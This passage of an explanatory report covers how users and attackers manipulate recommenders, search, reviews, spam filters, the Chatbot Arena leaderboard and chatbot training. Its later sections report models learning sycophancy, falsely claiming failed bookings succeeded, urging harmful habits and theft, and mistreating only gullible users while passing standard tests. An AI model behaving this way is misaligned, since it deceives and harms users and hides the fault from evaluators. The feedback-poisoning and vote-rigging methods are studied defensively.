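Majority users can help people who really do like a niche item by overrating it. A recommender has limited information and has to simplify people's tastes, so it may leave out a small group's preferences and recommend popular items to that group instead. If some majority users rate a niche item highly, the group's preferences become too prominent to leave out. But if those users exaggerate too much, the recommender treats them as niche users too, and their own recommendations get worse.

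Fedorova and colleagues tested this on data from Goodreads, a website where people record what they read. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained it again on data in which a group promoted ten niche books. Recommendations for readers who liked those books improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. However, the group contained 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, a scale of recruitment that few real campaigns could match.

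Their theory also suggests that such a campaign can benefit the platform it protests against. The platform serves niche users better, and participants interact with more content, which can increase advertising revenue.

### When several groups compete

A fan club rarely has a platform to itself. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended Hardt and colleagues' formula to any number of groups. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, rivals reduce a group's guaranteed success by at most

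(how often rivals use the group's signal) × (rivals' share of users / the group's share)

Only groups that want a different label count as rivals. Suppose a group makes up 1% of users and its rivals make up 3%. If 10% of the rivals' data contains the group's signal, the guarantee falls by 0.3. If 40% does, it falls by 1.2, which leaves no guarantee. Groups that use completely different signals don't affect each other in this way.

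Battiloro and colleagues suggest two ways to measure the success of a movement made up of several groups. One is how well its least successful group does, and the other is an average that gives larger groups more weight. They imagine neighbourhood associations that try to influence the software a city uses to plan climate measures. One association wants trees and another wants flood protection, but both want the city to adapt to climate change. The average could be high even if the smallest neighbourhood gets nothing.

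A group may need to be much larger to have a guarantee of success. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) calculate guarantees for a single group in populations of 500,000 to 2 million. In one test, their formula gives no guarantee for groups below about 6% of the population, which is at least 30,000 people. Smaller groups might still succeed, as the résumé experiment suggests.

### From personal feeds to a shared chatbot

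Research on recommenders gives good reason to think that chatbot users would also change their behaviour if they knew what the system learned from, though most have less reason to do so than recommender users. Someone who skips a cat video gets a better feed within minutes. Someone who gives a chatbot a false thumbs-down waits months for a new model and shares any improvement with everybody else. They will probably never know whether the rating had any effect, so they can't learn by trial and error as people do with their feeds.

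The music experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Participants who thought the study was about the general population's taste, like chatbot users, had no personal recommendations to look forward to. They rated 3.6 fewer songs than those who expected recommendations. But they still responded to information about the algorithm, and Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that learning which signals counted affected them less. Some people may therefore adjust their feedback out of habit or helpfulness, even when they don't expect to benefit.

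Memory and other personal features make chatbots more like recommenders. If a chatbot remembers that a user asked about divorce, it might bring the subject up when she wants help with a recipe. She can avoid this by using a temporary chat, much as people use private browsing to protect their feeds. She might also claim to be an expert to get more technical answers in future. Companies may train on the same conversations that fill a user's memory, so this behaviour could also change what the shared model learns about everyone, even if she only wanted to change how the chatbot responds to her.

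Strategic feedback can also cause problems when nobody means harm. Chatbot companies train new models on conversations with old ones, so they face the problem that Cen and colleagues describe. If users have learned that one model gives long answers unless they complain loudly, they will exaggerate how much they dislike long answers, and a new model trained on those complaints might become too brief.

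The theory of collective action applies less directly to chatbots. A freelancer can put the secret character in her own résumé and benefit from it, but for a chatbot, the closest equivalent to a rare signal is an obscure subject. Fans of a little-known band could probably supply most of the ratings on questions about it. But they would also ask most of those questions, so any change in the chatbot's answers would mainly reach the fans themselves.

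The theory also deals with choosing labels, while a chatbot writes text, and Hillel and colleagues mostly found text harder to influence than labels. The Goodreads test is a little closer to a chatbot because its recommender was a language model, but the model only chose books.

None of these experiments tested chatbot users, but researchers could adapt the music experiment to do so. They could tell some users that ratings count and others that follow-up messages count, then vary whether the feedback changes only their own chatbot or the one everybody uses. To detect false ratings, they would also need to ask users privately what they thought of each answer.

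## How search rankings, reviews and votes are manipulated

People who adjust their own feeds mostly want better videos or songs, but the hotel owner wants to change what strangers see, because she earns money when they book a room. Sellers, spammers and campaigners have had similar aims for decades, and have tried to manipulate search engines, review sites, spam filters and, more recently, public rankings of chatbots. Many of them had far more to gain than someone testing a music player for a study, so their behavior is a better guide to what people might do to a chatbot for profit.

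### Links and clicks in search

When Google started in 1998, its main innovation was to treat a link from one web page to another as a vote, and to give more weight to votes from pages that had many votes themselves. In the simplest version of this method, called PageRank, the score of page A is

score(A) = (1 − d) / N + d · Σ score(T) / links(T)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page T that links to A, and links(T) is the number of links on T. The constant d is usually 0.85.

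The formula can be exploited because every page gets the first term just for existing. If the hotel owner created 1,000 empty pages, each with a single link to her website, the formula would give her site 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times the score of a page with no links to it. Search marketers call such a group of pages a link farm.

Not all link campaigns were commercial. In 2003, bloggers agreed to link the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, and it became Google's top result for that phrase. This worked because Google treated a link's words as a description of the page it pointed to, and hardly anyone else was using those words in links. The phrase was a rare signal, much like the secret character in the résumé experiments. In 2007, Google changed its algorithm to stop most such campaigns.

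Commercial campaigns were larger. In February 2011, the New York Times reported that the department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding". An expert working for the newspaper found more than 2,000 pages, many on unrelated sites, that linked to the store using such phrases. Penney denied ordering the links and fired its search consultants. Google manually lowered the store's rankings, and within hours its page for one brand of suitcase fell from first place to 71st.

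In 2012, a Google update called Penguin began to penalise sites with suspicious links automatically. Businesses could now hurt a rival by buying bad links to its site. Since 2016, Penguin has mostly ignored such links instead of penalising the site they lead to.

Clicks can also act as votes. In 2023, Pandu Nayak, a vice-president for search at Google, testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company about Navboost, a system that uses 13 months of people's clicks to help rank results. He called it an important signal. His testimony contrasted with what Google employees had told website owners for years, that clicks were too noisy and too easy to fake to use directly in ranking. The court's 2024 ruling noted that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would need over 17 years to collect as much data as Navboost uses.

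There is much less public evidence that artificial clicks work. In 2014, the search consultant Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a phrase and click on his page, which rose from seventh place to first within a few hours. But he had no comparison page, so something else might have caused the rise, and later attempts had mixed results. A few hundred clicks are probably a tiny share of 13 months of data on a popular search, but they could be most of the data on a rare one.

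### Fake profiles and fake reviews

A collaborative recommender predicts how much a person will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) considers producers who lie to such a system so that it recommends their products more often than their competitors'. A producer opens accounts and uses them to rate many films in an ordinary way, so that they look similar to real users' accounts. He then uses them to give his own film the highest mark, or to give a rival's film the lowest so that the system recommends it less often.

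Suppose the system averages the ratings of the 20 most similar people who have seen the film, and all 20 gave it two stars. If 10 fake accounts look similar enough to replace 10 of them, and each gives the film five stars, the predicted rating rises from 2 to 3.5.

Lam and Riedl used a large set of movie ratings to test what makes these attacks effective. They looked at the recommender's algorithm, how easily its operator could detect the attack, the kind of item the attacker chose, and whether users saw predicted ratings or a list of recommendations. Systems that compared users were easier to manipulate than systems that compared items.

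The number of accounts a producer needs also depends on the item. *Properties of shilling*, from a university course at NUS, lists items with few or widely varying ratings as easier to manipulate. When few people have rated a film, a fake account has few real users to displace.

Most shopping and travel sites show every visitor the same average rating, so sellers who post fake reviews don't need to imitate anyone's taste. Some of the best early evidence of fake reviews came from hotels. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, in *Promotional Reviews* (2014), compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. They expected small independent owners to cheat more than big chains, because these owners keep all of the profit and have less reputation to lose.

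Independent hotels had more glowing reviews on TripAdvisor than their Expedia ratings would suggest, and the hotels near them had more bad ones. The study estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. That is a modest amount of cheating, since the average hotel had about 120 reviews. But the study could only measure differences between types of hotel, so it would have missed the fake reviews if every hotel had posted five.

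Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found that the review site Yelp had filtered out about 16% of reviews of Boston restaurants as suspicious. Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews when their reputation was weak, and more likely to have suspicious negative ones when they faced more competition. In separate work, Luca estimated that an extra Yelp star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%, an effect that came from independent restaurants.

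For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio joined private Facebook groups where sellers recruited people to buy a product on Amazon, post a five-star review and get their money back. They followed about 1,500 products. Ratings and sales rose while sellers were buying reviews, and a temporary change in Amazon's policy allowed the researchers to show that the manipulation itself had a large effect on sales. Amazon deleted many of the reviews but took more than 100 days on average, by which time a seller might already have profited. After sellers stopped buying reviews, one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

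Governments have recently made fake reviews riskier. A US rule that took effect in October 2024 allows the Federal Trade Commission to seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and the agency sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. The UK banned fake reviews in April 2025 and let its competition regulator fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. That year, Amazon and Google promised the regulator they would do more to find fake reviews and act against the businesses behind them. These laws target people who trade in reviews, and it is unclear whether they would apply to a thumbs-up that only a chatbot company sees.

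### Reporting spam as good mail

The closest parallel to false ratings in a chatbot comes from Gmail. Its spam filter learns partly from users, who can report a message as spam or mark one in the spam folder as "not spam". In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

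The spammers were hoping to make their messages look less like spam to the filter. Suppose a very simple filter scores a phrase by the share of messages containing it that users have called spam. If users have called 950 out of 1,000 such messages spam, the phrase looks 95% likely to be spam. If spammers then send 3,000 more messages containing the phrase to accounts they control and report them all as good mail, the share falls to 950 out of 4,000, or about 24%.

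Bursztein doesn't report whether any of the four attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter worked. An experiment on a simpler filter suggests that they might have if Google had taken no precautions. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the messages used to train SpamBayes, a filter that learns from examples, could make it useless. They also found attacks that stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. Gmail's filter is much harder to mislead than SpamBayes because it combines several classifiers with information about the sender's reputation.

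The spammers are in much the same position as the hotel owner. They supply the message and also judge it, just as she steers the chatbot towards an answer and then upvotes it. In both cases the click takes almost no effort and contributes to a system that serves everyone. The main difference is that a spammer can send a message to his own Gmail account and see whether it lands in the inbox or the spam folder, whereas the hotel owner has to wait for a new model to see any effect.

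Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing a new filter's decisions with the old one's before releasing it, and testing it on a fixed set of messages it must classify correctly.

Bursztein also describes people who use feedback to harm others. In 2017, a group from the internet forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its rank in Apple's and Google's app stores. Other attackers give fake likes to an innocent person's photo, to hide their own activity or get that person punished. Bursztein therefore advises companies not to assume that whoever benefits from fake feedback is responsible for it. Google had the same problem working out who was responsible for bad links.

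### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbots already have a public ranking that depends on the votes of strangers. On the website Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, it assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

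so a lead of 100 points means that about 64% of people should prefer A. This is the same assumption that developers usually make when they train a reward model, only on a different scale. AI companies advertise their positions on the leaderboard, and a good one can bring in customers and investors.

Because the models are anonymous, someone who wants to help one of them first has to recognise it. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this fairly easy. Asking a model for its name usually works, but Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal it. The researchers instead collected answers from 22 models and trained a simple program to tell them apart by the words they used. On suitable prompts, it could tell a chosen model from the others more than 95% of the time. A company can recognise its own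 model even more easily, because it can keep a record of the answers the model gives.

Three teams have estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking, using old votes from the site rather than interfering with the real leaderboard. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) and *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the attacker votes on every pair of models. In the study by Huang and colleagues, he votes only when he recognises the model he wants to help.

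| Study | Real votes in the data | What the attacker contributes | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 322 votes, after 18,000 prompts | Fifth to fourth |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 3,127 votes, after 206,000 prompts | Fifth to first |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 381 votes, after 24,000 prompts | 129th to 125th |
| Min and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 20,000 votes | Up about 10 places on average |
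| Fleisig and colleagues | Just over 100,000 | Fewer than 2,000 votes | Up two or three places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Just over 100,000 | At most 10,000 votes | Up as many as 20 places |

The number of votes needed to move a model one place in the ranking varies a lot. Huang and colleagues write that it takes fewer than 1,000, but in their results for the top five models it took from 163 to 3,125. Models that already had many votes were harder to move. Min and colleagues mention "hundreds" of votes in their abstract, although their main simulation used 20,000.

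In Huang and colleagues' study, the attacker needs many more prompts than votes because he has to wait for the right model to appear. With 129 models and two in each contest, any one of them appears less than 2% of the time. Min and colleagues showed that votes between other models can also help, so he doesn't have to wait. Suppose he wants model A to overtake model B, and the site shows him B and a weaker model, C. A vote for C lowers B's score. It also raises C's score, which makes A's past wins over C count for more. With 20,000 votes, an attacker who used this method raised his model about ten places, while one who voted only when his model appeared raised it about four.

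Fleisig and colleagues point out that the leaderboard in effect ranks models by their Borda count, just as a standard reward model ranks answers. The leaderboard therefore has the same weakness as the Borda count.

Fleisig and colleagues also found ways to manipulate the ranking without dishonest votes. One model could rise from 33rd place to 18th if someone added enough prompts in Hungarian, a language in which it did better than its rivals. Each vote would be a fair judgement of the two answers, but Hungarian would have too much influence on the ranking. As few as 500 such prompts changed some models' ranks. In another test, they added ten copies of an unrelated model, and the model they wanted to help rose from 19th place to fourth. That method requires someone to submit models to the site, which an ordinary voter can't do.

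Even without an attacker, the top of a ranking can depend on very few votes. In a study by researchers at MIT and IBM, removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, a leading model had lost to a much weaker one. The result means that the first two models were almost tied. It doesn't show that two false votes are enough to win, because the researchers searched the data for the votes that mattered most. MT-bench, a test with expert judges and 80 carefully written questions, was more robust, and changing its winner required removing 92 of 3,355 judgements.

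Dilution seems to protect a leaderboard better than it protected the models that Hillel and colleagues poisoned. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. If this held for Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, rising two or three places could take up to 100,000 false votes. Dilution probably protects leaderboards better because every honest vote helps determine the same ranking, whereas most ratings of a chatbot's answers have nothing to do with the hotel owner's question.

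### What Arena did about it

In a note published with Huang and colleagues' study in January 2025, Arena said it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate its leaderboard. The site already had software to block bots, limits on how fast people could vote and a way to look for malicious users. After the researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, it began adding logins and more checks that users are human.

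Huang and colleagues measure such defences by how much they add to the attacker's costs:

total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of learning to recognise the model

If the site has no defences, the attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing. He would spend about $440, nearly all of it on learning to recognise the model's answers. If the site refused to count repeated prompts, he would have to prepare new ones at about $2.20 each, and the 206,000 prompts needed to move the model from fifth place to first would cost more than $450,000. A company promoting its own model could pay much less, because it has other ways to recognise the model's answers.

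Arena adopted a milder version of this defence in July 2025. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes a system that finds the most repeated prompts and keeps only a limited number of votes on each. This removes about 10% of all votes, though most of those votes probably come from people asking common questions. The site also began using a language model to find and discard conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity.

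Dishonest voters are harder to deal with. An attacker who favours one model and otherwise votes at random stands out, but he can avoid detection by following the public ranking whenever his favourite isn't involved. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate ratings would expose him, because his votes would match the errors, but this would also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. In Min and colleagues' simulation, an attacker who made about 20% of his votes look normal reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the ranking places he would otherwise have gained.

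Fleisig and colleagues suggest a formula similar to the voting system in Nauru, a Pacific island country, which gives full credit for first place, half for second, one-third for third and so on. Kiribati, another Pacific country, uses the ordinary Borda count in some elections, and researchers have documented tactical voting and the nomination of extra candidates there. These tactics seem to work less well in Nauru. On Arena's data, a version of this formula reduced the maximum number of places another model could gain from copied models from 15 to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

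Arena has kept some features that are useful to an attacker. According to Arena's *FAQ*, people may vote as often as they like, and the site reveals the names of the two models immediately after each vote. Both features presumably help Arena attract honest voters.

### How chatbot training compares

Manipulation has become a business mainly where faking a signal is cheap, a better position brings in money, and the manipulator can soon see whether the attempt worked. A seller of fake reviews can show the customer each review he posted. A search marketer can check a website's position every morning and change tactics if it hasn't moved. Manipulation tends to be less common where one of these conditions is missing. For example, Expedia's reviews were more trustworthy than TripAdvisor's because posting a fake one meant paying for a room.

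The pattern has exceptions. The people who targeted George W. Bush and CNN weren't trying to make money, although they could quickly see what they had achieved. Arena's leaderboard seems to meet all three conditions, yet the site knew of no attempts to rig it in early 2025. Some may have gone unnoticed, but few companies would benefit from rigging it, and they would risk a scandal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also gives them a permitted way to improve their chances, by letting them test several versions of a model on the site before releasing one.

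Chatbot training meets the first condition. A thumbs-up is free, and many chatbots offer free accounts. It probably meets the second too, at least for sellers. A page of search results can list many hotels, but a chatbot may recommend only two or three, so a place in its answer could be worth more than a high position in search.

A hotel owner who rates a chatbot's answers to promote her hotel would struggle to tell whether her ratings had worked. She would have to wait a long time for a new model, which would differ from the old one for many reasons besides her ratings. A model's answers also vary each time it is asked the same question. If the old model recommended her hotel in three answers out of 20 and the new one did so in five, the difference could easily be chance. Even a large improvement might have come from a newspaper article about her hotel or a change in how the model searches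 the web. A broker who offered to rate answers for her therefore couldn't prove that his ratings had any effect.

This may not stop such brokers from finding customers, since people sometimes pay for marketing that doesn't work, but it should keep their business smaller than the trade in fake reviews. Bursztein recommends that companies reveal as little as possible to people who probe their systems, and reveal it late. Chatbot companies largely do this already, just because training a large model takes a long time.

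Web pages and online reviews are a more promising way for sellers to influence chatbots than ratings. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so the hotel owner can try this method and may see the effect within days. If few sellers are trying to manipulate chatbots through ratings, the main reason may be that the older methods still work, rather than that the training is hard to influence. Better protection against fake pages and reviews could make ratings more attractive to sellers.

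Faster training would make manipulation easier too. The coding assistant Cursor has a five-hour training cycle, so its users have a much better chance of seeing what their behaviour changes. A software company that wanted Cursor to recommend its product could try to influence it in the morning and check the results that evening. However, users would also notice a bad change sooner.

False votes on a public leaderboard could also affect chatbot training. The leaderboard Arena shares conversations with AI companies when it tests their unreleased models, to help them improve those models. If the companies also train on the votes, someone who rigs the leaderboard for its quick, visible rewards could unintentionally change later models.

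## What happened when chatbots learned from their users

Companies have let chatbots learn from the public for at least ten years, sometimes with bad results. In the best-known early cases, users tried to make a bot misbehave. In the better-documented recent cases, companies trained their models on signs of users' approval, and the models learned poor ways to earn it even when users weren't trying to cause harm.

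### What Tay learned and what it repeated

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the personality of an American teenager that talked to people on Twitter and two messaging apps. Microsoft said Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. CNN (2016) described Tay as one central program that anyone could talk to and that picked up new language from its conversations. If so, anything one user taught Tay could reach every other user.

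In less than a day, Microsoft's chatbot Tay was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. It also denied the Holocaust in reply to users' questions, as Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune. Microsoft took Tay offline and blamed a coordinated attack. People still cite Tay as proof that users can corrupt a chatbot that learns from them.

Much of Tay's worst material required no learning. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user typed next, and members of the forum 4chan shared instructions for doing this on the first afternoon. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) looked through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed.

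Other offensive tweets weren't copies. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". According to CNN, people also tricked the bot into agreeing with hateful statements. But a bot can agree with a user because of what he has just typed, without learning anything that affects its next conversation. The remark about Gervais might have come from text Microsoft used to build Tay before its release. Tay also contradicted itself within 15 hours, calling feminism a cancer and declaring that it loved feminism.

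According to PCWorld, many people believed that Tay also added the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary, but Microsoft's apology didn't explain how the attack worked. Proving this would require an example of Tay using a phrase that one user had planted, unprompted, with another user, and nobody seems to have published a clear one. Tay is therefore good evidence that people will try to spoil a public chatbot for fun, but it only weakly supports the claim that they changed what it had learned.

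The repeat command resembles the first step of the attack Hillel and colleagues tested, but their attacker also gives the repetition a thumbs-up, which turns it into training data.

### Hostile users of BlenderBot 3

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, planning to train it on their conversations. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) mention Tay as an example of what hostile users can do. Meta collected the conversations and trained the bot on them later, in large batches, which gave its researchers time to study the data first.

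In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they describe as fairly arbitrary. By this measure, they found that 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial and that about 30% of participants behaved this way. Many of these people were probably swearing at the bot or testing its limits, so these figures measure hostility, which is much more common than gaming.

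Hostile users often rated the bot fairly. Xu and colleagues had paid workers judge some of the same answers, with these results:

| Answers that users | Judged good, ordinary conversations | Judged good, adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Didn't rate | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Marked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Marked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

The bot gave worse answers in hostile conversations, which explains part of the gap in the first row. In both groups, the paid workers preferred answers that users had liked to answers that users hadn't rated. The workers called an answer bad slightly more often when a hostile user had marked it as off topic than when an ordinary user had. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile conversations was genuine. Ordinary users' feedback wasn't especially reliable either, since the workers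 saw nothing wrong with 44% of the answers these users had marked as inappropriate.

Xu and colleagues then used the data to train a reward model and tested how often it could tell good answers from bad ones. When trained only on users' ratings, it was right 80.7% of the time. Removing users whose ratings looked suspicious raised this to 82.0%. When trained only on the paid workers' judgements, it was right 88.8% of the time, even though there were only about 23,000 of those, compared with about 94,000 user ratings. Trolls therefore seem to have done less damage than ordinary carelessness and disagreement, unless the filter missed most of them.

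How the bot learned from its users also affected the quality of its answers. In tests on a smaller version, training it to imitate users' own messages, the kind of learning people feared in Tay, lowered the share of good answers from 83.3% to 79.0%, as scored by a reward model. Training directly on users' ratings raised the share to 85.1%. The share reached 89.5% when the researchers first trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to rate all the bot's answers.

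Training on feedback alone didn't make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the smaller version's share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Extra training on safe replies raised that share above 99%. The finished bot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good answers 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original.

### Learning from helpers and ignoring trolls

Some of the same researchers studied how to find the users worth learning from. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which users label messages as safe or unsafe and a small language model learns from the labels. Each training set had only 200 messages, about ten per user. Half came from honest helpers and half from simulated trolls.

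Their most successful method uses the rest of the data to check each user:

1. Split the messages into several parts, and for each part, train a model on all the others.
2. Use that model to predict the labels in the part it hasn't seen.
3. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, discard everything from that user.
4. Discard any single labels from the remaining users that disagree with the predictions.
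5. Train the final model on what is left.

The table shows how often the final model made mistakes. The perfect filter is one that knows exactly which labels are false.

| Type of troll | What the troll does | No filter | Filter for single labels | Filter for users and labels | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gives the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Does the same with messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
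| Safe | Calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Calls everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels carelessly | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Sends only subtle unsafe messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Checking users works better than checking labels one at a time because most trolls give themselves away through repetition. Another of their methods combines both kinds of evidence in one score:

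score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the user's other labels, and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose two users give the same label, with f at 0.6 and α at 0.5. If g is 0.9 for the first user and 0.2 for the second, the label scores 0.75 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A filter with a cut-off at 0.5 keeps the first user's label and drops the second's.

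Ju and colleagues also tested the methods on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations and again found that looking at users as a whole helped.

Filtering made the results worse against gaslight trolls. All their messages are subtle, so the model has little basis for contradicting their labels. The filter for single labels caught only 12% of their contributions, and most of what it removed was honest. The hotel owner is more like a gaslight troll than an ordinary troll, because she is consistent and a model has little basis for contradicting her on her subject. Wang and colleagues later called this problem the signal-or-noise dilemma.

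Tay and BlenderBot 3 were far weaker systems than today's chatbots, and their failures don't show what would happen now. Neither the research described so far nor OpenAI's and Cursor's accounts of their own training problems include a confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of users deliberately changing a released chatbot through ratings or conversations. The closest case is the text that Pliny the Liberator planted for DeepSeek R1, but it reached the model through public web pages. A company might not notice a successful attempt, though, or might not announce it.

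### The update that flattered everyone

In most of the recent failures, the model has instead learned to please its users too well. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

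OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

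This can happen even if no one removes the primary signal. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1 on that signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the primary signal | Weight of users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Training favours the honest answer with the first set of weights and flattery with the second, even though the two answers and people's opinions of them don't change.

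Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The automatic tests looked good, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who had tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

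Users' approval was part of the training, and it was also part of the reason OpenAI released the model. A test based on approval couldn't reveal that the model had become too good at winning it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

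Users could have contributed to this change without intending to. They gave a thumbs-up to answers they liked, and on average they favoured agreement slightly too much. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests an organised campaign. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback likely amplified the change. Because the company altered several things at once, nobody outside it can tell how much these ratings contributed.

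### An experiment with simulated users

Williams and colleagues produced a more extreme version of this effect in the laboratory about half a year before the update. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, and had it talk to simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the answers from 1 to 10.

After each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated 1/16 as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on both groups with KTO, the method Hillel and colleagues also used, and then began the next round with the new model. They stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

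The simulated users came to the chatbot in four kinds of situation, with about 128,000 different openings in all.

| Situation | What the user brings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking, that the user wants to continue | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, room or table, although the booking tool always fails | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
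| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user into it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | Agree, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets was thinking of stealing medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock so that nobody would notice. Williams and colleagues found similar changes in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion weights.

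In these first tests, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers therefore reran the therapy conversations with a mixture of gullible users, who rewarded encouragement, and independent users, who preferred sound advice. The model's input included notes about each user's character, similar to a chatbot's memory.

Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice. It treated the gullible users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share.

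Dilution fails here because the model doesn't have to choose one way of treating everybody. Suppose a gullible user rates encouragement 3 points higher than good advice, and an independent user rates it 3 points lower. If 2% of users are gullible, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3 = −2.88

so training discourages it. Encouraging only the gullible users changes the average by

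0.02 × 3 = +0.06

which is small but positive. The independent users' ratings don't push against this, because their conversations haven't changed. They would count against it only if the model couldn't tell the two groups apart.

The model easily learned to tell gullible users from independent ones. In one test, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gullible users and blue for independent ones. The model learned to mistreat users who liked red faster than it had when the notes described users' character. In another test, the notes and opening messages were identical, so the model could tell users apart only by the later conversation. With equal numbers of each kind of user, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of those with independent ones.

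### Remedies that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither worked well. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, but even when it made up 75% of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. When only 2% of users were gullible, the model scored no differently from the original on these tests, even without the extra safety training, because it misbehaved only with gullible users and the tests didn't include any.

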